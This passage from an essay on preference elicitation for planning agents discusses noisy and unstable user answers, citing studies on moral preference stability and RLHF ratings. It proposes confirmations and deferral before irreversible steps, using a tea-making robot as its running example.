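Finding out every wish takes more questions, because as the list grows, the agent has to be surer of each answer to have the same chance of getting them all right. In *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, Gu, Li and Xu (2025) point out that it is enough to ask about each of n facts a number of times proportional to log n. They also prove that for many problems no method can do better by more than a constant factor. One such problem is finding whether any route connects two points when each question covers only one link, much like a robot's search for a permitted route.

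These results assume that each repetition gives the user a fresh chance to answer correctly. Gu and colleagues mention another model in which repeating a question always produces the same answer. That model better fits a user with a lasting misunderstanding, in which case the agent has to ask a different question.

### Questions without a settled answer

So far, the user has had a true answer but sometimes failed to give it. The user may also not have made up their mind. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw some of the same pairs again in up to ten sessions over two weeks, in a different order each time.

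In the larger of the two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. When nearly everyone agreed on a pair, people made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. On three pairs that were more controversial, they departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Of the 52 people, 47 changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. They took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. For one pair of patients, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People changed their answers most when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally.

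In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, answers to the same question changed 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to consider fewer facts about the patients over time, while others' answers seemed to vary at random.

Choosing who gets a kidney is much harder than choosing tea, so these rates may not apply to household tasks. But the same pattern could cause problems for a planning agent. The agent asks whether a fact belongs to the true goal, and the formalism can't represent answers like "only just" or "it depends on the day". The user may not care much about a close call, but their answer can decide whether the agent goes ahead or gives up.

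People also answer questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of research on this to warn companies that train language models on people's ratings. It cites a classic 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave answers that had little to do with their earlier ones. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey also changes the results greatly.

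A planning agent could offer that option too. If the user doesn't know whether they want something, the agent can leave it on the list of possible wishes and provide it if possible. The agent would need to return to the question only if the wish conflicted with something else.

Wording can also change an answer without changing the facts. Ghafouri and colleagues give the well-known example of people judging a treatment differently when its 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. Similarly, "Do you want a lemon left in the bowl?" and "May I use the last lemon?" are about the same lemon, but the second draws attention to what the user would lose. An agent could ask both ways to find out whether the answer depends on the wording.

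This check doesn't work if the user misunderstands a term. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each can still answer consistently. A user who takes "good leaves" to mean fresh leaves, when the term stands for expensive leaves in the agent's model, will give the same misleading answer every time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user understands the features the robot asks about.

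Finally, a question can create the wish it asks about. Someone who hadn't thought of lemon may want it once the robot mentions it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction and don't merely reveal them. On this view, a system that only tries to give people what they say they want can't tell whether it is respecting their choices or shaping them. But people don't adopt every suggestion. The business students in Bond, Carlson and Keeney's study gave low ratings to the objective that the researchers had invented.

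### Catching mistakes before they matter

Showing the user what will happen can help when they misunderstand a term or haven't decided what they want. The robot can hold up the tin instead of asking about "good leaves". It can offer lemon tea with an empty bowl, or plain tea with a lemon left over, instead of asking about the tea and the bowl separately. The user then chooses between possible outcomes and sees that they can't have both lemon tea and a leftover lemon.

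*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a similar planning system. The user asks questions about a plan, and the system explains how the goals depend on one another. The user can then decide which goals to insist on in the next plan. This helps only if the agent's predictions are right and the user examines them carefully. Zheng and colleagues found that people are less likely to do so after answering questions.

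The agent can also save repeated questions for steps that the user can't undo. Suppose it needs two "yes" answers before it does anything irreversible. If each answer is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly believes it has permission falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance that it wrongly believes permission has been refused rises from 10% to 19%. The extra wrong refusals are worth accepting to prevent a greenhouse fire, but not to prevent a dirty teapot. If two of 22 questions concern irreversible steps, the user answers at most 24 questions instead of 66.

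Asking "are you sure?" right after an answer may achieve little. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, a message after each choice named the patient who was about to get the kidney and let people go back. People went back in fewer than 2% of trials, even for the controversial pairs. The message may have caught slips, but it missed most of the changes in people's answers between sessions. A confirmation might work better just before the irreversible step if it described the consequence, such as "the water will shatter the lamps", instead of asking "may I use the hose?"

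The user's last chance to correct an answer is while the agent is working, so the agent can put off steps that would rule out a correction. For example, the robot can boil the water and brew the tea before it cuts the only lemon. Before each step, it can check whether it could still finish the job if any one of the user's answers turned out to be wrong. With five answers, this takes up to five planner runs per step. The user has to be watching, though, and some effects, such as money leaving an account, are hard to see.

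A correction doesn't tell the agent whether the earlier answer was a mistake or the user changed their mind on seeing the lemon. The difference doesn't affect this cup of tea, but it matters if the agent stores answers for later, because the agent should forget a mistake but replace the old answer when the user has changed their mind.
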